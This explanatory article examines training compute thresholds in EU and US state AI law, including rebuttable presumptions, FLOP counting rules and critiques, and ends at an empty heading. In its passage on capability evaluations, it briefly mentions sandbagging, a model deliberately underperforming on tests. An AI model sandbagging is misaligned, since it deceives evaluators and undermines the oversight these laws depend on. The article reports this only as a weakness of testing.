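# Training compute thresholds as presumptions that trigger AI capability evaluation

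## What it means to presume risk from training compute

A training compute threshold is a legal rule that places duties on an AI developer only when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set amount. Those duties may include giving notice, testing the model or publishing a safety plan. The European Union has such a threshold in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. President Biden set another by executive order in 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. All of these thresholds rest on the assumption that a model trained with more computation can do more, and so can do more harm. They differ in what a developer can do if that assumption is wrong for its model.

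### Compute and capability

These models consist of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve the outputs. Each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton (2026) compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

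A FLOP count is a total number of operations, while the figure chip makers advertise, FLOP per second, is a speed. Policy papers sometimes confuse the two. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second" while discussing thresholds that are all totals. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to convert a speed into a total. An NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of those chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year. The American threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many. In practice chips run well below their rated speed, so a real training run would need more.

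A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it could enable serious harm. Testers might ask the model for help with the difficult steps in making a pathogen, or have it try to break into a practice network. CSIS recounts that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, and that the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Nobody could have inferred that ability from the number of operations used to train the model.

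A developer can also estimate training compute before it can test a model's capabilities, because it decides before training begins how many chips to rent and for how long. Testing has to wait until there is a model, although developers can test unfinished versions during training. They can also make general forecasts using the scaling laws that Heim and Koessler describe, which are regular statistical relations between training compute and a model's average error on its training task. But lower average error only tends to go with greater capability, and developers cannot use it to predict which particular skills a model will have. Heim and Koessler argue that the first filter in a regulatory system should be something a regulator can measure easily and early, which for now excludes capability evaluations.

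Neither training compute nor a model's capabilities measure risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and points to industries that regulate it directly. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can produce a trustworthy number of that kind for an AI model. The paper therefore treats compute as the easiest of the three to measure but the worst proxy for risk, and risk estimates as the most relevant but least reliable, with capabilities in between. A law that presumes risk from compute infers what a model can do from the size of its training run, and then infers what harm might follow from those capabilities.

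### How a presumption works

Courts have long used presumptions for facts that are hard to prove directly. Suppose a landlord must show that her tenant received a notice. She can prove that she addressed the letter correctly, stamped it and posted it, but she did not see it arrive. Many courts will presume that the tenant received the letter on proof of posting alone. The tenant may then offer evidence that it never came, such as the envelope that the post office returned. If he offers none, the court will find that he received it.

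This is a rebuttable presumption because the tenant may show that the letter never arrived. A rebuttable presumption is a rule that treats a fact as true once another fact is shown, unless the affected party proves otherwise. If the presumption were conclusive, the court would treat the letter as received even after seeing the returned envelope.

Rebuttable presumptions differ in how much a challenger must do to overcome them. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence ordinarily require the challenger only to produce some evidence, after which the other side must persuade the court in the usual way. Stricter presumptions also shift the burden of persuasion to the challenger, who then loses if the court is left in doubt.

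Like the letter, the European threshold has a fact to prove and a fact to presume. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, the fact to prove is that training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The fact presumed is that the model has high-impact capabilities, the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities is classed as one "with systemic risk", meaning the large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and is subject to extra duties. Recital 112 in the Act's preamble, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, combines the two inferences, so that regulators should presume the systemic risk itself once a model meets the threshold.

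According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52* page, the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, must reject arguments that fail to demonstrate this. That wording looks like the stricter kind of presumption, in which the duties stay if the evidence leaves the Commission unsure.

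### From the count to the duties

A presumption based on compute and a test of capability can be joined into one procedure.

1. Count the compute. The developer adds up the operations, or forecasts them before training, and compares the total with the threshold.
2. Presume the risk. Above the threshold the duties begin, although nobody has yet shown that the model is dangerous.
3. Test the model. Evaluations replace the guess with evidence about this particular model.
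4. Keep or lift the duties. If the evidence shows that the model lacks the capabilities in question, the regulator releases the developer. Otherwise the duties continue.

Heim and Koessler recommend something close to this. They would use compute as an "initial filter" that gives regulators visibility into a model and makes its developer invest in understanding it. They would not let compute alone determine which safeguards the developer must ultimately adopt. They think precautionary safeguards can start at the threshold, provided the developer can later drop any that prove unnecessary.

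Presuming risk first means that the developer has duties while its model's capabilities are still uncertain. If a regulator had to establish dangerous capabilities first, the developer would have no such duties throughout training and perhaps for some time after release. In the EU, the duties continue even while the Commission considers a rebuttal, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025; "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Model evaluation is one of these duties, and a provider may also offer benchmark results as evidence against the presumption, so the same tests can serve both purposes.

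Steps three and four can remove a large model from the class if the evidence shows it is harmless, but they cannot add a small model that is dangerous. A model below the threshold is not presumed safe, and the EU deals with dangerous small models separately, through designation, which lets the Commission decide that a model has systemic risk whatever its training compute.

### Presumption, fixed trigger, outside evaluator

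The EU's rule contains all four steps. The American state laws attach duties directly to the compute count, with no presumption in between. They use a fixed trigger, which is a threshold that imposes duties once it is crossed, and evidence about the model cannot lift them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is typical. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, and it imposes duties on developers of such models. A developer could dispute the count or argue that its model is too specialised to be a foundation model, but could not avoid the duties by proving that the model is harmless.

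In practice, a fixed trigger binds a developer just as a conclusive presumption would, but its justification is different. A legislature that presumes danger is committed to the belief that every model above the threshold is dangerous. To set a fixed trigger, it needs to believe only that models of this size are worth knowing about. That is easy to defend as a reason to require a published report, but much harder to defend as a reason to impose an expensive duty.

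State laws mostly impose the less burdensome duties. According to a California State Assembly analysis of that state's law, SB 53, a developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. One that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and publish a safety framework, which must describe how it evaluates capabilities. Illinois also requires a large developer's framework to describe how it assesses whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk", roughly a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer with reassuring test results includes them in its published report but remains subject to the law.

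Crossing a threshold can also trigger testing by an outside evaluator instead of the developer. Some US federal proposals would work this way. The closest European equivalent is the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance with the AI Act. According to CSIS, signatories must bring in third-party evaluators for models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find qualified experts. In Illinois, the enacted law requires a yearly independent audit, from 2028, of whether the developer has complied with the law's provisions on frameworks and reports. The auditor examines documents and internal controls but has no duty to test the model, so CSIS is misleading when it lists Illinois among the states that require third-party evaluation.

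| Rule | Threshold | Status, December 2026 | Main consequences | Can evidence about the model lift them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Yes |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Over 10^23 FLOP, and able to generate language, or images or video from text | In use, not binding | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Yes, if the model lacks generality |
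| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Notice to the government, results of adversarial testing, report on security | No |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol, means of shutting the model down, incident reports | No, in the vetoed text |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Transparency report, incident reports; safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
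| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Enacted, effective 1 January 2027 | Close to California's, plus disclosure filings | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Enacted July 2026, main duties from 2027 and 2028 | Close to California's, plus yearly compliance audit | No |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | As California SB 53 | Bill, as of June 2026 | Close to California's | CSIS describes no such route |
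| Michigan H.B. 4668 | $5 million in compute for a model, and $100 million across models in 12 months | Bill, as of June 2026 | Safety framework, third-party audit | CSIS describes no such route |

Several of these entries have changed recently, and older summaries get them wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says SB 53 applies from 1 January 2026, whereas CSIS gives January 2027. The later date is for New York's RAISE Act, which the governor brought into line with California's law by signing amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the New York threshold previously had a second condition of $100 million in compute costs,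 which accounts from 2025 still include. In Europe, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category, and the figure in Article 51 is still 10^25.

The lower European threshold, 10^23, is looser than a presumption. It comes from guidelines in which the Commission explains how it reads the Act, and it helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls it "not an absolute rule". A model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of things, and a model below it may count if it is general enough. Evidence about a model can therefore support either including or excluding it, whereas at 10^25 the provider's evidence can only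 support excluding it.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25, a gap that developers cross in about twenty months if training compute keeps growing at its recent rate. Heim and Koessler put that rate at about four times a year since 2010.

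## Why training compute is used as the first screen

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes time and scarce expertise, so a regulator needs a quick, easy way to decide which models to test. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best measure available for this. They say it tracks capability, is easy to measure and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Developers know it early, outsiders can check it, and it rises with a developer's budget, so a threshold mostly spares small firms. The link with capability matters most, because without it compute would be useless for deciding which models to test. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this link is "perhaps the most controversial" part of their case.

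### How well compute predicts capability

The argument for screening models by training compute is that more compute lowers a model's average error, or loss, and lower loss tends to go with better performance. On this argument, better performance raises risk because people can misuse the model for more ambitious purposes and because more people come to rely on it, so its failures do more damage.

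Research on scaling laws supports the link between training compute and loss well. The links between loss and capability, and between capability and risk, are weaker. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though in several cases performance improved again with still larger models. Risk also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

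Later data put numbers on the relation between compute and performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute, C, with its score, y, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Their equation was:

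ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + release period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to it, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. If nothing else changed, a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69% with ten times the compute.

Compute explained 80–90% of the variation in performance at the frontier, but only 32% across all 809 models. The difference arose because the leading developers increased their spending so quickly. Training compute for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while improvements in method shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. Differences in method matter much more away from the frontier. Even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for developer and release date, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency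 needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th percentile to reach the same performance.

This pattern suits a rule meant to find the leading models, but it gives much less reason to think that a model trained with little compute is weak. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period.

The study has gaps that matter for regulation. It relies on outside estimates of compute for some proprietary models, although scaling remained the main driver of frontier progress when those models were left out. MMLU-Pro does not measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. On a test of difficult mathematics, the efficiency gap between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, which suggests that a developer that concentrates on one skill can achieve much better results than expected from its compute. A developer might do the same,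 deliberately or not, with a dangerous skill.

Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. When they added ten early ones, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that trend in data from the research group Epoch AI, but it leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lacked compute estimates. The evidence is therefore weakest for reasoning models, which regulators now care about most.

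A regulator who uses one compute threshold for all dangers also assumes that models have something like a general level of ability. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* provides decent support for this. The median rank correlation across 17 benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean that every benchmark ranked the models in the same order, and it is 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject categories. A model that does well at mathematics and coding will probably do well at biology too, although a correlation of 0.68 still allows for models that are much better at some subjects than others.

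### Timing, verification and cost

Training compute is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's specifications or its hardware use. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method for counting it, but think the details are unimportant while training runs are growing so quickly. That is fair for a model far above the threshold, but when a model is close to it, the details determine whether the developer has any duties.

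Developers need to know early whether they will cross the threshold because some duties make sense only during training. For example, a developer that expects to cross it can protect the unfinished model from theft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request, uses the term "determination time" for when a developer can know this. It notes that regulators can hardly expect a developer to follow rules on training data if the developer learns only after release that they applied.

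Outsiders can check compute because most developers train on large clusters of chips, often rented. The company supplying the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. To show why this is useful, the California report cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many decided it did not.

Evasion is harder to assess. A developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a worse model, whereas it could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark with little loss of real ability. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives developers one more reason to look for methods that need less compute. Heim and Koessler regard such improvements as natural progress rather than circumvention. The distinction matters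 little to a regulator, because a capable model below the threshold escapes attention whatever its developer intended.

A compute threshold spares small developers because few start-ups or university groups can afford a training run large enough to cross it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed cheap chip rental and left out staff and earlier experiments, so the real cost was higher. This protection weakens over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys was doubling about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

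A legislator who wants to protect small firms could instead exempt companies with few employees. The California report advises against general rules of that kind. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, produced highly influential models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also had few employees by the standards of big business. A headcount rule could exempt all of them and cover a large manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

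### The alternatives

Heim and Koessler compare compute with ten other measures. The ratings below cover six of the eleven and are their own judgements, which they present as a first pass.

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to evade | Available before training | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Yes | Medium to high |
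| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

A model's parameter count is easy to measure but can be a misleading guide to its ability. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any given input, so a developer can greatly increase the total without a matching gain in ability. A developer can also remove parameters after training with little loss of ability. The amount of training data can be counted too, but there is no agreed measure of its quality, and a small amount of good data can replace a large amount of poor data. Training compute reflects both model size and the amount of data, because increasing either one takes more operations.

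The number of users helps estimate how much damage an accident could do. But a developer does not have that number before release, and it would not help estimate the danger from a stolen model.

Capability evaluations are the main alternative to a compute threshold, since they measure something much closer to what the regulator wants to know. A law could in principle require them for every model instead of setting a threshold. Heim and Koessler object that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, and that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Developers may also choose flattering tests, or a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Thorough testing is expensive, and in 2024 few outside organisations could do it. Heim and Koessler rate capability evaluations "medium" for ease of measurement, which seems high given these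 problems.

The California report recommends that a threshold by default measure whatever the law is meant to control, so a law against misuse would use test results. But it finds no settled answer on which tests are trustworthy enough. It concludes that compute should not be used alone and that, "if training compute thresholds are used at all", they may work best as an inexpensive initial filter.

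Regulators in other fields already use simple filters in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. A large platform may turn out to be harmless, but its size is a good reason to assess its risks.

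### What each kind of threshold should decide

If compute is only a filter, another criterion must determine what the developer has to do about a dangerous model. Koessler and colleagues give different roles to three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold selects models for scrutiny and for a few precautions, such as better security. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must add safety measures or stop. A risk threshold specifies how much harm, at what probability, society will accept.

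Ideally, decisions would be based on the risk threshold, as they are in aviation, but Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. There have been few incidents from which to calculate probabilities. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable, so neither has all the relevant information. A company that may release its model only if the estimated risk is low also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

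One proposal is to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would first decide how large an increase in the probability of, for example, a biological attack it would tolerate. Analysts would then map the steps by which a model could contribute to such an attack and estimate how much help it would have to give to exceed that limit. That level of help becomes the capability threshold. The probabilities are still uncertain, but analysts can debate them in advance, which leaves testers the more manageable task of checking whether each model reaches the threshold.

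Heim and Koessler add that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and less final the duties attached to it should be. They would also keep most AI law independent of compute, since a small model can infringe copyright and a hiring tool can discriminate however little compute was used to train it.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker is much more critical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concludes that compute thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Hooker led Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere.

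Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep outperforming large ones. Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters did better than Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data and better training methods, including the use of large models to generate training material for small ones.

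These comparisons concern parameters, which are only one ingredient of compute. A common approximation puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of text on which the model trains. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text therefore uses the same compute, so some of the small models that did better had less of a compute disadvantage than their size suggests. Hooker also says that no deployed model had yet reached 10^26 operations and that only a handful would meet the European threshold, so most of these comparisons were between models that neither threshold would have flagged. They show that compute ranks ordinary models badly, as the later figures from Mertens and colleagues confirm, but they are weaker evidence on whether the few models above a high threshold are the most capable.

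Hooker's point about improvements after training is harder to answer. A developer can let a model reason step by step, give it a search engine or feed it whole books, all with little or no extra training compute. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites estimates that such techniques can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators set a lower threshold to leave a margin, though in 2024 they doubted that such techniques would let a model skip several generations of scaling. A year later the California report listed the shift of computation from training to use among its reasons not to rely on training compute alone. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to regulate AI models in use, finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to the computation a model uses after training. It still describes the thresholds as a useful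 way to identify potentially capable models at the training stage.

She also doubts that anyone can say where the threshold belongs. Coding has improved fairly predictably with compute, while progress in other skills has been erratic. No government, she writes, has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Her best example is the lower threshold of 10^23 operations that the 2023 American executive order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model, xTrimoPGLM, had already been trained with six times that much compute without seeming any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

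Hooker thinks fixed thresholds work well for things that change slowly, such as birth weight or the effect of alcohol on drivers. The relation between compute and performance changes every year, so she would prefer a threshold that changes as the field does and an index that combines several measures. Compute could still be one of those measures, so her position is closer to her opponents' than her conclusion suggests.

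### When a filter is good enough

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds. In one of her examples, two models use the same compute but only one has had safety training, and a compute threshold treats them alike. This would be a serious defect if the threshold determined their final treatment, but if it only triggers testing, the testers can tell the two models apart. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, makes a similar case. It acknowledges that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but argues that new dangers would probably appear first in the models with the most training compute, because these had consistently been the leading language models.

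Using training compute only as a first screen answers the complaint that a threshold includes harmless models, but it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold. Several recent models below it have been capable enough to make this a practical concern. The argument also assumes that models above the threshold are then tested and that the results affect how they are regulated, which is not true under every law with a compute threshold.

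Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold flags 40 models, including 9 of the dangerous ones. Testers examine those 40 with a test that detects 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). On average, they will find 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 dangerous models and raise false alarms about 31 × 0.1 = 3.1 harmless ones. They could instead give all 200 models the same test.

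| | Compute filter, then test | Test every model |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 40 | 200 |
| Dangerous models found | 8.1 | 9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1.9 | 1 |
| False alarms | 3.1 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 72% | 32% |

Filtering by training compute first avoids 160 tests and about 16 false alarms. It prevents most of the false alarms because dangerous models are rare. When 190 of 200 models are harmless, even a fairly accurate test produces more false alarms than correct detections. Nearly a quarter of the 40 models flagged by the filter are dangerous, so an alarm from testing one of them is much more likely to be correct.

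Testing only the 40 flagged models instead of all 200 finds 0.9 fewer dangerous models on average. It takes about 5 tests to find each dangerous model in the flagged group, and would take about 178 in the other 160. That much testing is hard to justify if the worst a missed model could cause is a costly fraud, but perhaps worthwhile if it could cause an epidemic. The regulator could also use the resources it saves to test the 40 more thoroughly. If this raised sensitivity to 100%, it would find 9 dangerous models, as many as by testing all 200 at the original standard.

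The filter also burdens developers of harmless models. Under a rebuttable presumption, duties apply at first to all 40 flagged models, including the 31 harmless ones. If the regulator accepts the test results, it lifts the duties for about 28 of those 31, and also for 0.9 dangerous models that the test wrongly cleared.

These results assume that the threshold flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models. If better methods let developers build more of the 10 with compute below the threshold, the 40 flagged models might include only 6 of them, and the same test would find 5.4 on average. That is still three times as many as the regulator could expect to find by testing 40 models at random, but it would miss nearly half of the dangerous models.

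## How training compute is counted

A compute threshold works as a filter only if a developer and a regulator calculate roughly the same training compute for the same model. The main training run is easy to count. Disputes arise over whether to include other computation, such as later rounds of training or generating synthetic training data. A model near the threshold may therefore exceed it under some definitions but not others.

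The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain far more detailed counting rules than any of the American statutes. The guidelines are not binding, but they guide the Commission's enforcement. Providers may choose how to estimate compute, and the guidelines describe two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips used to train it.

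### Estimating from the model's design

The usual approximation of six operations per parameter for each token comes from the two passes of training. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. For P parameters and D tokens, the total is:

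C ≈ 6 × P × D

Repeated text counts every time. One of the Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

At 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the model is 10% below the European threshold. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Generating the attempts requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, and training on them requires the usual six. At eight operations for each of 100 billion parameters, 2.5 trillion tokens of attempts take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This raises the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

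Crossing the threshold should not surprise a developer, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts and to keep a running count in case their plans change. Recital 111 of the AI Act mentions only work done "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats anything the provider does to a model after release as part of that model's lifecycle. A model could therefore cross the threshold after its release.

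The factor of six applies to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so P should be the number used per token. If a model has 1 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, setting P to 1 trillion would overstate its training compute tenfold.

The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. According to the 2020 scaling-law research that the guidelines cite, this work is negligible if the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once. The Commission applies this test to the number of parameters instead, which is far larger than the width, so any large language model passes easily. If a model is 10,000 numbers wide and trains on stretches of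 120,000 tokens, the omitted work is about as large as the work counted. A developer that trains heavily on long documents needs a fuller calculation.

### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, called utilisation (U):

C = N × L × H × U

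In one example, the Commission gives NVIDIA's H100 chip a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 4.9 × 10^18 operations per second and would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

| H100 chips | Utilisation | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 23 days | 234 days |
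| 10,000 | 30% | 39 days | 390 days |
| 100,000 | 50% | 2.3 days | 23 days |

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to know, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If a developer assumes 50% utilisation but the chips achieved 40%, its count is 25% too high. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, and the Commission leaves this repeated work out of the total.

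All other operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trains in 8 bits has to use the higher speed in its calculation.

A regulator can use one method to check the other. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one possible way to verify a declared figure. Suppose the developer in the example declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but rental records show that it used 10,000 H100s for 40 days. The two counts agree only if utilisation was about 26%, which is possible but low enough for the regulator to ask why.

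The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30%. If a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Because the duty to notify depends on the estimate, a provider acting in good faith may have a model slightly over the threshold without knowing it.

### What belongs in the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission tells providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar but narrower rule, under which providers would count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies. They also warned that their evidence was thin. Only DeepSeek had published details of how it trained its reasoning models and divided up its compute, so the study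 relied partly on informal conversations with AI companies' employees.

Under the Commission's broader rule, the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model) can count. Suppose a developer uses a 200-billion-parameter model to write 1 trillion tokens of practice problems and keeps the best tenth. Generating the tokens takes 2 × (200 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer must count all of this compute, because it could not have picked the best tenth without producing the rest. But if the data is publicly accessible, the developer need not count any of the compute, since the data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

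A merged model's training compute includes the compute used to train the models it combines. If a developer averages the parameters of two models that it trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the averaging takes almost no computation. The same rule applies when a developer starts training a new model from an existing model's parameters.

A developer that copies another model's parameters must count the compute used to train that model. The Commission does not require this for distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher". It does not explain the difference, but the reason may be practical, since the teacher can belong to another company that has no obligation to tell the student's developer how it trained the teacher. If the teacher generates private training data for the student, the compute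 used to generate that data still counts, as with other synthetic data.

Providers may also leave out the computation they use for testing, failed experiments and training reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes experiments because they improve the model only through what staff learn from them. Excluding them keeps the count manageable, but two developers with identical totals may have used very different amounts of computation for research.

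### The lower European threshold

For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the parameters. The 4 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate synthetic data in the example above would therefore count towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

The Commission derived the lower figure from another recital, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. It estimated the training compute of eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and the estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The largest model took the least compute to train and a model with only 1 billion parameters took the most, so ranking the eight by parameters alone would have given a quite different order.

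The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because its examples below 10^23 came from research by universities and non-profit groups, and it did not think these examples represented the models the Act should cover.

The criterion also depends on what a model can generate. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. But a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, because it can do only one kind of task. The Commission also excludes models that only play chess or forecast the weather.

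### When another company modifies a model

The original provider adds the compute from any later training it does to the total from the initial training. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The example model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Another company would have to train the model on roughly 6 trillion more tokens to use that much. In its FAQ, the European Commission describes one third as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. The Commission expects the rule to matter more as companies spend more on modification.

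The threshold is a fraction because modifying a larger model takes more compute. Training on the same extra text takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters, so a fixed number would include small changes to large models and exclude large changes to small ones.

Often the modifying company will not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it cannot reasonably estimate the amount, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the original model's compute. This substitute is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. It can be much stricter than the main rule. For a systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the main rule gives 2 × 10^25, six times the substitute, so a company planning a very large modification has good reason to ask the original provider how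 much compute it used.

A company that exceeds this threshold when modifying a model already classed as having systemic risk takes on the duties for such models, because the Commission presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The guidelines give reasons for expecting a significant change at one third, but cite no experiment showing that the change occurs there rather than at a tenth or a half.

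### The American definitions

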